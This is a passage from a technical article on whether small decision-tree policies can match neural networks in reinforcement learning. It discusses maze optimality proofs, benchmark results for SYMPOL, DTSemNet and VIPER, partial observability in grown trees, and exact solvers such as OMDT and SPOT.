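Optimists about interpretable models expect the restriction cost to be small, and their general reason is the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equal models behind Rudin's argument. For a class of prediction models F with error rate L, best model f\* and a tolerance of ε, it is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

The statistician Leo Breiman suggested in 2001 that many problems have a large set of this kind. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2019 result by survey co-author Lesia Semenova and others, which found that a large set is more likely to contain interpretable models but does not guarantee one.

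The survey's evidence that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and number of past strokes. On such data, most learning algorithms are about equally accurate, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, is often hard to beat. For raw data such as images, the survey says neural networks currently have an advantage.

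Small departures from the best model can hurt performance far more in control than in prediction. A classifier that disagrees with the best one on 1% of cases can have an error rate at most one percentage point higher. This leaves room for many models that perform nearly as well as the best one, some of them simple. In the grid world, however, a single wrong action, left instead of down in the top right cell, halves the average return.

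The number of near-optimal policies for a task therefore depends on its dynamics, above all on whether the controller can recover from a wrong action. The 2019 result is about prediction and doesn't establish how many such policies a control task has.

### A maze always has an optimal tree

For one family of control problems, there is a proof. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, show that a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree with depth

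$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

The O means the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. In two or three dimensions, 2^d is 4 or 8, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few questions.

In these mazes, the agent moves one step at a time between points with whole-number coordinates. The obstacles are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and an agent that tries to enter an obstacle stays where it is. The optimal policy reaches the goal in the fewest moves from any starting point.

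A two-dimensional maze with one obstacle is enough to show the construction. The obstacle extends from x = 2 to x = 4 and y = 1 to y = 5, and the goal is at (6, 2). The agent may walk along the obstacle's edges.

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole plane, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal. Here the vertical lines are at x = 2, 4 and 6, and the horizontal ones at y = 1, 2 and 5. They divide the plane into rectangular cells, each of which is either completely free or completely blocked. The points where lines cross are called corners.
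2. Calculate the distance V(c) from each corner c to the goal. There are at most (2k + 1)² corners, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can do this. From (2, 5), the agent needs 7 moves, along the top of the obstacle and then down. From (2, 2), it needs 6 moves and passes underneath.
3. From any other point s, go to the corner of the surrounding cell with the smallest total d(s, c) + V(c), where d counts the horizontal and vertical moves to that corner.

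Suppose the agent starts at (0, 3), to the left of the obstacle. The route through (2, 5) takes 4 + 7 = 11 moves and the route through (2, 2) takes 3 + 6 = 9, so the agent should go underneath. Throughout this cell, the shorter route depends only on whether y is greater than 4.

The central step in the proof is that a detour to a corner never adds moves. Suppose a shortest path leaves a cell through the middle of its right side. The goal lies on one of the horizontal lines, so the agent must eventually move up or down to such a line. Until then it stays in a strip between two horizontal lines, and every cell it crosses there is free from top to bottom. It can therefore make the vertical move before it leaves the first cell, and pass through a corner instead, without changing the total number of moves.

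The tree finds the agent's cell by binary search. It tests whether x is to the left or right of the middle vertical line, repeats this with the remaining half of the lines, and then does the same for y. It then compares the cell's corners (at most four). With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction, so the tree needs about eight tests for x, eight for y and three for the corners, or 19 in total.

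A tree of this depth gives up no performance, however complicated the maze. But the tree can still be very large, because the lines for 100 obstacles can create about 40,000 cells, and each cell gets at least one leaf of its own. A person could work out one action with 19 comparisons, but nobody could read the whole tree. In their 2025 work on measuring interpretability, Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and her co-authors assume such trees are interpretable because they are trees.

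The questions are also harder than those in an axis-aligned tree. Comparing two corners on the same side of a cell involves one variable, as in "is y greater than 4?", but comparing diagonally opposite corners involves both x and y, so the theorem needs oblique tests. Their thresholds depend on the distances V(c), so checking one requires redoing the shortest-path calculation.

The bound becomes useless as the number of dimensions grows. A cell has up to 2^d corners, and the tree compares them one after another. Choosing a single action therefore takes up to 255 comparisons with eight dimensions, the number of variables in Lunar Lander, and almost 17 million with 24. (The proof also uses a separate binary search for each dimension, so its count is closer to d log k + 2^d, which makes no difference when d is fixed.) The bound improves if only a few coordinates of the starting state differ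 from zero, but there is no reason to expect this of a moving machine.

The construction also assumes that the designer knows every obstacle in advance and can plan the route instead of learning it by trial and error. Mansour and colleagues allow only one kind of randomness, a fixed probability α that the agent stays where it is. Each move then takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, which lengthens every route by the same factor and leaves the best one unchanged. The theorem does not cover other kinds of noise, such as a robot sometimes slipping sideways, which Mansour and colleagues list as an open problem.

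They suggest that drug dosing in intensive care resembles a maze, with the maximum doses as obstacles. But a patient's response to a drug isn't a fixed step in a known direction. The theorem refutes the general claim that an optimal controller has to be a black box, but it gives no estimate of how much performance an insulin pump would lose by using a tree policy.

### Small trees against networks

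Sceptics have good reason to doubt that small trees can match deep reinforcement learning in physical control tasks. The right action often depends on a combination of variables, such as position and speed together. On a plot of the two variables, the boundary between "push left" and "push right" is then a sloping line. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each step requires another split. Even *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, which introduced SYMPOL, says that the method may not be ideal for environments that model physical relationships.

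Its returns on five control tasks are nevertheless mixed rather than uniformly bad:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL reaches the maximum score of 500 on Cart-Pole, so it gives up no performance there, and its trees average 39 nodes. In Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing itself up and each time step loses a point. SYMPOL's trees need about eight more steps than the network. The three policies are practically equal on MountainCar.

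Whether the tree for Pendulum is good enough depends on the threshold. Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved at −400, and SYMPOL's trees score well above that. Ringer and Tokic argue for −200, because a pendulum that stays close to upright should lose no more than one point per step over 200 steps. By that standard, the trees fail and the network narrowly passes. On Lunar Lander, both kinds of tree clearly fail, scoring below zero when the usual threshold is 200.

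Marton, Grams and colleagues also repeated the experiment with A2C in place of PPO. The gap remained on Lunar Lander, where SYMPOL scored −85 and the network 208. On MountainCar, SYMPOL scored 58 and the network 0, because the network failed to learn with A2C. A network trained with PPO scored 95, so the A2C result doesn't show that trees are better than networks at MountainCar.

Trees do better in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that includes DistShift. The inputs are categories, such as whether the cell in front contains lava, so a question about one variable is often just what the task requires. The highest possible reward is close to 1:

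| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| DoorKey | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| LavaGap, small | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| LavaGap, large | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

In DoorKey the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and in LavaGap it must find the gap in a strip of lava. SYMPOL scores within about 0.01 of the network in four of the five tasks and well above it in the large LavaGap. The distilled trees match or slightly beat SYMPOL in DoorKey, the small LavaGap and DistShift, so training a tree directly isn't always worth the extra effort. Marton, Grams and colleagues suggest that distillation is easier in worlds with simple rules and little randomness.

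The network is also a poor baseline in the large LavaGap. One tree scores 0.953, and an ordinary network could represent the same policy, so the network's score of 0.760 must be due to its training. The depth-8 tree that copied the network scored slightly higher than the network but far below the best available tree.

### Walking robots and formulas in the leaves

Trees do less well on larger control tasks. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled neural experts into roughly 40,000 small policies of 15 types and compared them. The small policies almost always matched the expert on classic control tasks, but fell short on average on MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks involve robots that walk, hop or swim. Among the types, small networks matched the experts most often in classic control, while trees did best on Atari games with a list of objects as input.

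The distilled trees in Ringer and Tokic's pruning study are much larger, with up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. Their results show where extra size helps and where it doesn't:

| Task | Tree | Network it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-Pole | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −86 | −84 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On Pendulum, where a depth-8 tree had scored −854, the tree policy now performs close to the network, though both vary a lot between episodes. The tree policy loses no return on the swimming robot, but loses 44% and 54% on the running and walking robots.

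Reporting a task as "solved" hides these losses. Kohler and colleagues set the threshold for HalfCheetah at 3,000, so a tree that gives up almost half of the network's return would still pass easily. For Walker2d, a score of 1,815 passes Ringer and Tokic's threshold of 1,500 but fails Kohler and colleagues' 2,000. Kohler and colleagues say they adapted some thresholds because they found them too restrictive.

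Ringer and Tokic say the limit on leaves probably caused the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but a distilled tree can also perform worse because it copies the original policy poorly. The losses probably also depend on what the leaves contain. If every leaf holds a fixed action, a tree with 1,024 leaves can use at most 1,024 combinations of forces across Walker2d's six motors, whereas a network can adjust each force smoothly.

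*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* compares two versions of DGT, a method that trains oblique trees with straight-through gradients. Each leaf holds either a fixed force for every motor or a linear formula that calculates the force from the current state. On Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with 24 state variables and four motors, the formulas raised the average return from 78 to 245. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuously adjustable engines, they raised it from 132 to 268. The results with fixed forces varied widely between training runs, but the improvement is large in both tasks.

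The paper's method, DTSemNet, did better still. It represents an oblique tree as an equivalent neural network, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. With formulas in the leaves, its trees scored 325 on Bipedal Walker and 282 on the adjustable lander, while the networks scored 315 and 276. So at least on these tasks, a tree can match the return of a network of similar size.

But the tree becomes much harder to read. The Bipedal Walker tree has a height of 7, which allows 128 leaves. Each leaf has four formulas with 25 numbers apiece, and each of the 127 internal nodes compares a weighted sum of 24 variables with a threshold, for a total of about 16,000 numbers. The controller is formally a decision tree, but a person reading it would face much the same problem as with a small neural network.

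The formulas may also contribute more than the tree. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht reported that linear policies found by simple random search were competitive with the reinforcement learning methods of the time. Kohler and colleagues cite this work as showing that linear policies can solve MuJoCo tasks. A linear policy is a tree with no questions and a formula in its only leaf. For HalfCheetah, a robot with 17 variables and six motors, it needs about 100 weights, which makes it much simpler than the neural networks normally used for such robots at the time.

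Given that history, a weak result for a simple policy is not proof that the task needs a complicated one. The history is less helpful to someone who wants a readable controller, because a hundred weights acting together are also hard to interpret.

### Seven trees for one spacecraft

Lunar Lander is the task on which the sceptics' case looks strongest, at least with SYMPOL's numbers. The policy receives eight variables, which describe the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. In the standard version it fires one of three engines or none. Here are the results of seven ways to make a tree for it:

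| Tree | Trained to | Questions use | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | earn return | one variable | about 28 | −57 | 241 |
| ICCT | earn return | one variable | up to 32 | −85 | 245 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | copy a network | one variable | about 136 | −150 | 241 |
| VIPER | copy a network | one variable | over 1,300 | 87 | 245 |
| Ringer and Tokic | copy a network | one variable, perhaps two | up to 1,024 | 233 | 149 |
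| DGT | earn return | weighted sums | up to 32 | 184 | 245 |
| DTSemNet | earn return | weighted sums | up to 32 | 252.5 | 245 |

The SYMPOL and depth-8 tree rows come from Marton, Grams and colleagues. The rows for VIPER, DGT, DTSemNet and ICCT, which like SYMPOL trains axis-aligned trees directly, come from *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*. Depending on the row, a tree gives up about 390 points or gains 84.

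The cleanest comparison is between DGT and DTSemNet, because both trained oblique trees of the same height on the same task. Being limited to such trees therefore lowered the best possible score by the same amount for both. DTSemNet earned 69 points more, so at least 69 points of DGT's shortfall must come from its failure to find a better tree. Someone who had tried only DGT might have concluded that a tree with 32 leaves can't quite land the craft.

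VIPER probably loses even more performance by failing to find the best tree of its size. Its trees have over 1,300 leaves and average 87 points, while Ringer and Tokic's tree earns 233 with at most 1,024 leaves. Since the best tree with 1,300 leaves can't be worse than the best with 1,024, VIPER appears to have missed a tree that was at least 146 points better. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiments are separate and Ringer and Tokic follow INTERPRETER's method, which can also test the difference between two variables. The paper on oblique trees describes VIPER's performance on this task as comparable to DTSemNet's, but its reported scores, 87 for VIPER and 252.5 for DTSemNet, don't support that.

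Ringer and Tokic's row also shows how a weak teacher can distort the comparison. Their tree outscored the network it copied by 84 points. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But the network averaged only 149, which means it hadn't solved the task. Other networks reach more than 240, slightly above the tree's score, so the information loss of −84 reflects the weakness of this teacher more than the quality of trees.

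DTSemNet's result is the best evidence that a small tree can be enough. Its networds had about as many parameters as its trees, which may have limited the networks' performance. This doesn't seem to have mattered on Lunar Lander, since SYMPOL's separately tuned network reached almost the same return. It may matter more in DTSemNet's StarCraft II exercise, where the tree scored 15.5 and the network 10.5. A larger network might have scored higher there.

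The DTSemNet tree for Lunar Lander has up to 31 decision nodes, each with eight weights and a threshold, for up to 279 numbers. SYMPOL's trees average about 27 decision nodes, each with one variable and one threshold. Readers may well prefer a small network to the oblique DTSemNet tree. When Kohler and colleagues plotted return against their two proxies for readability, a network gave the best trade-off on Lunar Lander.

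Anyone who requires each split to test a single variable needs to know the return of the best axis-aligned tree with about 30 leaves, which none of these experiments establishes. The scores of SYMPOL and ICCT are discouraging, but they are only lower bounds on that return.

Ringer and Tokic's pruning results suggest that the true value may be much higher. On the version of Lunar Lander with adjustable engines, they pruned a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its return fell from about 237 to 206. That is still above the threshold of 200, although the spread of 91 means that many landings must have scored below it. Earlier in the same run, the tree averaged only 164 with 126 leaves. A larger tree can always do at least as well as a smaller one, so the low score at 126 leaves was due to the order of pruning or chance rather than the limit on size.

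The 206 can't directly replace SYMPOL's −57 because the engines work differently in this version. But the score makes it less likely that most of the almost 300-point gap between SYMPOL and its network comes from restricting the policy to a tree. If good axis-aligned trees of that size exist for the standard version, neither SYMPOL nor ICCT found them.

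## Why good tree policies are hard to find

Training can miss a good small tree for several reasons. Some affect every method that trains trees, while others depend on how the method builds them.

### A tree is harder to adjust than a network

Training improves a neural network through many small corrections, each changing its behaviour slightly. Most small changes to a threshold in a tree have no effect on the tree's behaviour, which is why SYMPOL needs approximate gradients.

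When a change does have an effect, it can be very large. Suppose the first question in a Lunar Lander tree is about height, and training has set the leaves on one side to brake hard just before touchdown. If training then replaces that question with one about tilt, those leaves still brake hard, but they start to receive states from high above the ground, where hard braking is a mistake.

The training data shift at the same time, because a controller learns from the states that its own policy reaches. Better policies also produce longer and more varied episodes. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* gives this as one reason that SYMPOL collects larger samples as training proceeds. SYMPOL also uses weight decay, which pulls each node's scores for the variables towards zero. This stops one variable's score from rising so far above the others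 that the node can no longer switch to another variable.

Trying every tree isn't practical either. With eight variables, ten possible thresholds for each and four actions, a tree with seven questions and eight leaves can take 80⁷ × 4⁸ forms, or about 10¹⁸. There are just as many classification trees, but a program can build one greedily, choosing each question by how well it separates the labels in a fixed dataset. A controller has no such labels, and whether the action at one leaf is good depends on the actions at the others. In the top left cell of the four-cell grid world, for example, "right" is a good action only if the tree then chooses "down" in the top right cell.

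### Growing a tree one question at a time

In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues introduced a way to grow a tree with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner gets extra "information-gathering" actions, each of which tests one variable, such as "is x ≤ 1?". It also gets a lower and an upper bound on every variable, which record what the tests have established so far. Kohler and colleagues examined this method closely in their 2026 paper, which is also the source of the grid world.

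A question narrows the bounds and leaves the agent where it is. An ordinary action such as "right" moves the agent and resets the bounds to their widest values. Each question earns a fixed reward ζ, which the designer sets to encourage or discourage larger trees. Here is the optimal one-question tree at work in an episode that starts in the top left cell:

| Step | Agent's cell | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Action | Reward |
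|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (yes) | ζ |
| 1 | Top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Go right | 0 |
| 2 | Top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
| 3 | Top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 0 |
| 4 | Goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
| 5 | Goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 1 |

Every pair of steps is one pass through the tree, from the root to a leaf. To extract the whole tree, a program first looks up the policy's action at the widest bounds. If that action is a question, it becomes a node, and the program repeats the lookup with the bounds that follow from "yes" and from "no". If it is an ordinary action, it becomes a leaf.

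Each question takes up a time step, so an agent at the goal running this one-question tree collects its reward of 1 only every second step. If ζ is zero or negative, a tree with no questions scores higher during training. If ζ is 1 or more, the best strategy is to ask questions forever and never move. For almost all values between 0 and 1, the one-question tree is best.

### Why the learner can't have the full state

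The program can extract a tree only if the policy's action depends solely on the bounds. If the learner also received x and y, it could go right or down immediately. Testing their values would serve no purpose, so there would be no tree to extract. The designer therefore has to hide x and y from the policy.

This makes the task much harder. At steps 0, 2 and 4, the agent is in three different cells, but the bounds are identical, so the policy must choose the same action in all three. After going right from the top left cell, a policy with memory could infer that x is now above 1 and go down without checking. But an ordinary tree depends only on the current state, so the policy can't use memory either.

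Kohler and colleagues show that this amounts to finding a deterministic memoryless policy for a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller receives only part of the state. Such a policy never chooses at random and uses only the latest observation. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, even when all the rewards and transition probabilities are known. In the grid world, x and y each have three possible pairs of bounds, which makes nine combinations, and there are six actions if the learner can query either variable. That gives 6⁹, or about ten million, deterministic memoryless policies, compared with 4⁴ = 256 ordinary policies for the same four cells.

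The best memoryless policy may also not be a tree at all. These are the average returns in the training problem with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, including the rewards for questions:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Go right or down at random, without questions | about 98 |
| Optimal one-question tree | 73.9 |
| Tree that sometimes asks a second question | 73.7 |
| Ask questions forever | 50 |
| Always go right | 49.75 |

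The random policy always reaches the goal eventually and spends no time on questions, so a policy-gradient method, which searches among random policies, will tend to move towards it and away from the tree. If a program then keeps only the more probable action, the resulting policy always moves right or always moves down.

Q-learning has a different problem, because it keeps one estimate of the value of going down at the widest bounds, although this action is excellent in the top right cell and useless in the bottom left one. The estimate is an average over the cells, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, and those visits depend on the policy. Changing the policy in one place can therefore change the estimates everywhere else. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every state, but this needn't be true here. For example, always going down earns 99 from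 the top right cell, more than the tree earns in the training problem, but nothing from the bottom left one.

### How often training finds the tree

Kohler and colleagues tested Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) and policy gradient, along with an asymmetric version of each. In the asymmetric versions, training uses the hidden state to improve the value estimates, but the finished policy doesn't need it. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1.

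None of the six algorithms found the one-question tree reliably. The most common result was a tree with no questions, and at ζ = 0.5 Q-learning returned one in almost all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the right tree more often than the ordinary versions. When ζ was outside this range, a trivial policy was optimal, and the algorithms learned it consistently.

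A second experiment compared three versions of the task, with ζ fixed at 0.5 where there were questions. It covered a wide range of training settings (192 combinations for Q-learning), with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning's success rates were:

| Task | What the policy receives | Optimal policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | x and y | 50% |
| Grid world with questions | x, y and the bounds | 50% |
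| Grid world with questions | The bounds only | 3% |

The success rate stayed at 50% when the researchers added questions, and fell to 3% when they also hid x and y. This is good evidence that the missing information causes most of the difficulty. Even in the plain grid world, the rate is only 50% because the results include runs with badly chosen settings.

Asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa found the tree in all ten runs with their best settings, so the task is possible. But each algorithm's best settings came from 768 combinations, which is a lot of tuning for a four-cell grid, and the success may be partly luck.

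As a further check, the researchers used a classification problem written as a control task, in which answers don't affect which example comes next. Each of the four points has one of two colours, and one question is enough to sort them by colour. Here the bounds contain all the useful information, because every point within them is equally likely to be the current one. Past actions make no difference, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the bounds as its states. Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradient all consistently learned the optimal tree.

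Classification also rewards each correct answer immediately, while the grid world gives a reward only at the goal, so this comparison alone wouldn't prove that hidden information causes the difficulty. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the delay before the reward is similar in both versions with questions.

The researchers also repeated Topin and colleagues' experiment on a version of Cart-Pole with a maximum score of 200, using trees of depth at most 2. The original paper had reported that growing trees and imitating a network gave similar results. In the repeated experiment, the best settings for growing trees averaged 139 with a modified PPO and 53 with a modified DQN. Individual trees reached 175 and 160, respectively, but the most common result was a trivial policy that repeated one action or one question forever. The two experiments may differ because the original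 paper left out some details, such as how it limited the depth.

Imitation did much better. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and VIPER found a tree with two questions that scored the full 200. This tree pushes right if the pole is turning right faster than 0.539 radians per second, and otherwise pushes in the direction the pole is leaning. So a tree of the required size could get the full score, but someone who ran the modified PPO only once and got the most common result would have seen a score of about 12.

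### Trees with a fixed shape

The partial-observability result applies to trees that a learner grows through questions, but not to SYMPOL, which fixes the number and arrangement of nodes in advance and learns their contents. SYMPOL passes the full state through the whole tree in a single step, so none of it has to be hidden during training. Its difficulties come from the missing gradients, the abrupt effects of changing a question and the shifting data.

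A tree whose shape is fixed in advance may be too small for any setting of its thresholds and actions to give a good policy, or so large that someone has to prune it afterwards. A learner that grows its own tree could in principle weigh each extra question against the return it brings, which is the main attraction of Topin and colleagues' approach. Kohler and colleagues nevertheless advise against trying to overcome the partial observability, and recommend fixed shapes or imitation instead.

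### Copying a network may mean copying the wrong things

Imitation is easier because the network supplies an action to treat as correct in every state, which makes the search close to ordinary classification. But the tree is then trained to agree with the network, and a tree that agrees more often can still perform worse at the control task.

The grid-world expert that goes left in the goal, where its choice makes no difference, shows how bad this can get. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and is equally likely to start in any cell. The expert needs one move on average to reach the goal, so it spends about 99 of the 100 steps there:

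| One-question tree | Agreement on the expert's steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left | 99.5% | 49.75 |
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | 1% | about 99 |

As before, returns are discounted over an episode without a time limit. The first tree agrees with the expert at least as often as any other one-question tree, but it earns only half the return of the second. A learner that maximises agreement would reject the optimal tree for disagreeing with the expert in the one cell where every action is equally good.

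DAgger, which adds the expert's answers for states that the copy visits, doesn't solve this problem. The first tree gets stuck in the top row when it starts there, so each new round adds about 25 "go down" examples per episode in the top right cell. But the same round adds about 50 "go left" examples in the goal. Both cells belong to the same leaf, so the leaf still outputs "go left".

VIPER improves on this by giving more weight to states where the choice of action matters according to the expert's value estimates. With accurate estimates, the goal cell would get no weight, but the expert's way of breaking ties still mattered in the experiments by Kohler and colleagues.

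Weighting also can't help when the expert's plan is too complicated for a small tree. For example, a network might take a robot along a short route with many turns, when a small tree could follow a slightly longer route with only two rules. The training data records the actions the network would take under its own plan, so it may never describe the longer route, and the tree learns a poor version of the short route. Even the closest copy a small tree can make may therefore not be the best small tree. This doesn't matter on Cart-Pole, because simple rules already balance the pole.

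### Solvers that look for the best tree

Another approach is to give the whole problem to a mathematical solver. Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer did this in 2023 with OMDT, short for Optimal MDP Decision Trees. OMDT builds on a standard way to find an optimal policy with linear equations. Let φ(s, a) be the number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less because of the discount. The solver then maximises

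$$\sum_{s,a} \varphi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

under the condition that, for every state s,

$$\sum_a \varphi(s,a) = T_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,\varphi(s',a')$$

The left side counts all visits to s, and the right side adds the episodes that start in s to the arrivals from other states. OMDT adds whole-number variables for the question in each node and the action in each leaf, and requires the policy to take, in every state, the action of the leaf that the state reaches.

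The solver repeatedly splits the set of possible trees and calculates an upper limit on the return that any tree in each part can achieve. It discards a part when that limit is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far. If no part remains, the solver has proved that its tree is the best of the allowed size. Any remaining shortfall from the best possible policy must then come from restricting the policy to such trees, rather than from a failure to find a better one. In Vos and Verwer's tests, trees of depth 3 often came close to the best possible return.

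OMDT needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores et al., 2025) puts OMDT's practical range at about 1,000 to 10,000 states and tree depths of up to about 5 to 7. On tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, OMDT took hours to outperform VIPER. Lunar Lander has six continuous variables and two yes-or-no ones, so dividing each continuous variable into ten steps would produce four million states. Engineers would also have to estimate the transition probabilities of a real machine, and the solver's tree would be optimal only for that estimate.

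SPOT reduces the running time by splitting the problem into rounds. In each round, it calculates the long-run value of every action under the current tree, keeps those values fixed and looks for the tree that maximises

$$\sum_s w(s)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s, \pi(s))$$

where Q_old(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the old tree afterwards, and w(s) is the weight of state s. With the values fixed, the states no longer affect one another except by sharing a tree. The solver can calculate an upper limit for each state separately and spread the work over several processors.

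For FireWire, a communication protocol with 4,093 states, one round at depth 3 took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, while Gurobi, a commercial solver, took more than three hours. For another protocol, with 7,958 states, one round took 43 seconds, while Gurobi didn't finish within about four hours. Problems with few states can also be hard. Neither method could prove a solution optimal within the time limit for a game with only 625 states, where a tiger chases an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid.

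This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. If a policy can choose freely in every state, picking the best action under the old values never makes it worse. But a small tree may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, so a round can lower its return. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the best tree when a tree of the allowed size can match the best policy of any kind, that is, when the restriction cost is zero. In their main experiments, they also limited each round to five minutes, so SPOT may not always have found the best tree for the round.

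The table shows normalised returns for trees of depth 3 after one hour. In the last column, SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes:

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, starting from OMDT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administration, version 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| Wireless network, version 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
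| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network, version 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

If 1 stands for the best possible policy, as it usually does on such a scale, a tree with at most eight leaves matches that policy on the smaller wireless network and nearly matches it on the larger one. These results directly show that good small trees exist for some problems with thousands of states.

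A search can return a poor tree even when a good one exists. On FireWire, three methods had the same limit on tree size, and two of them found almost nothing useful, although one possible tree scored 0.638. With a depth of 4, OMDT's tree scored −0.010 after an hour, worse than its tree of depth 3, even though every tree of depth 3 is also available at depth 4. A better starting point doesn't always help either. It lowered SPOT's result for the tiger and the antelope from 0.841 to 0.653.

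### What a failed search is worth as evidence

A poor tree is weak evidence that no good tree exists, unless the method used usually finds good trees when they exist. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a good small tree exists, then tries a method that finds such trees only 3% of the time when they exist, like Q-learning with hidden states on the grid world. If the method returns a bad tree, the probability that a good one exists should fall only to about 49%. If the method found such trees 90% of the time when they exist, the same failure should lower the probability to about 9%.

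For most methods and tasks, nobody knows this success rate. SYMPOL's perfect score on Cart-Pole and its good results in MiniGrid show that direct training can work, so its failure on Lunar Lander is some evidence that no good small tree exists for that task. The evidence would be stronger if SYMPOL had a good record on similar physical tasks for which the best small tree is known. Several failures by related methods are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all have the same cause. For example, ICCT and SYMPOL both train axis-aligned trees with gradients.

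An engineer can estimate the training method's success rate by building a simplified version of the task with a few thousand states, finding its best small tree with an exact solver, and checking how often the method produces a tree that performs nearly as well. The simplified task may be easier than the real one, so a high success rate there doesn't prove the method will do as well on the real task. But if the method often misses the best tree even on the simplified task, its failure on the real one is only weak evidence that no good tree exists.

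## Where trees fail: images, many variables and long-range planning

An exact solver can show whether a good small tree exists, but only for tasks with a few thousand states. Video games, street scenes and the board game Go have far more. A tree can fail on such a task because there are too many variables, the variables are pixels, the controller needs information from earlier observations, or the right action depends on a long series of later moves. These problems need different remedies, and making the tree larger rarely helps.

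### From 20 variables to 180

In their 2025 comparison of small policies, Kohler and colleagues gave the Atari policies a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. A policy solved a game if it reached the neural expert's score or a human score, whichever was lower, which meant 14 points in Pong and 2,000 in Seaquest. Small trees solved Pong, where the list contains 20 numbers. No policy in the study solved Seaquest, which has 180 numbers and 18 actions.

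They also trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict how simple the policies for a task would be from seven attributes of the task, such as episode length. The number of state variables was the most important attribute, with 81% of the total importance for a program's running time and 36% for its size.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The study covered only 16 tasks, and every task with more than 24 variables was an Atari game, so the forest couldn't separate the effect of many variables from that of other features of Atari games. Part of the effect is also automatic, because a tree can leave out irrelevant variables while a linear policy has a weight for every variable and action. A linear policy for Seaquest has 180 weights for each of 18 actions, or 3,240 in total, however simple the game is.

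The failure on Seaquest also has several possible causes. The trees had at most 128 nodes, only about 400 of the roughly 40,000 policies were for Atari games, and all of them imitated a network, so a better tree of the same size may exist. The small neural networks in the study also failed on Seaquest, so the result doesn't show that trees do worse than networks of similar size.

However, there is a mathematical reason to expect trees to become very large when a game has many similar objects. Suppose there are ten enemies, and the submarine should fire whenever at least one of them is level with it, to within five pixels. When none is level, each enemy is either above or below the submarine, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No leaf can cover two of these combinations, because it would also cover positions in between, where an enemy is level. The tree therefore needs more than 1,000 leaves,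 even with oblique questions, to represent a rule that fits in one sentence.

If a designer adds one variable, the vertical distance to the nearest enemy, the tree needs only one question. Nobody has shown that a policy needs this exact rule to score 2,000 points in Seaquest. But the example shows that a tree may need to be huge because of how the designer described the state, even when the task is simple.

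### Why a test on one pixel means little

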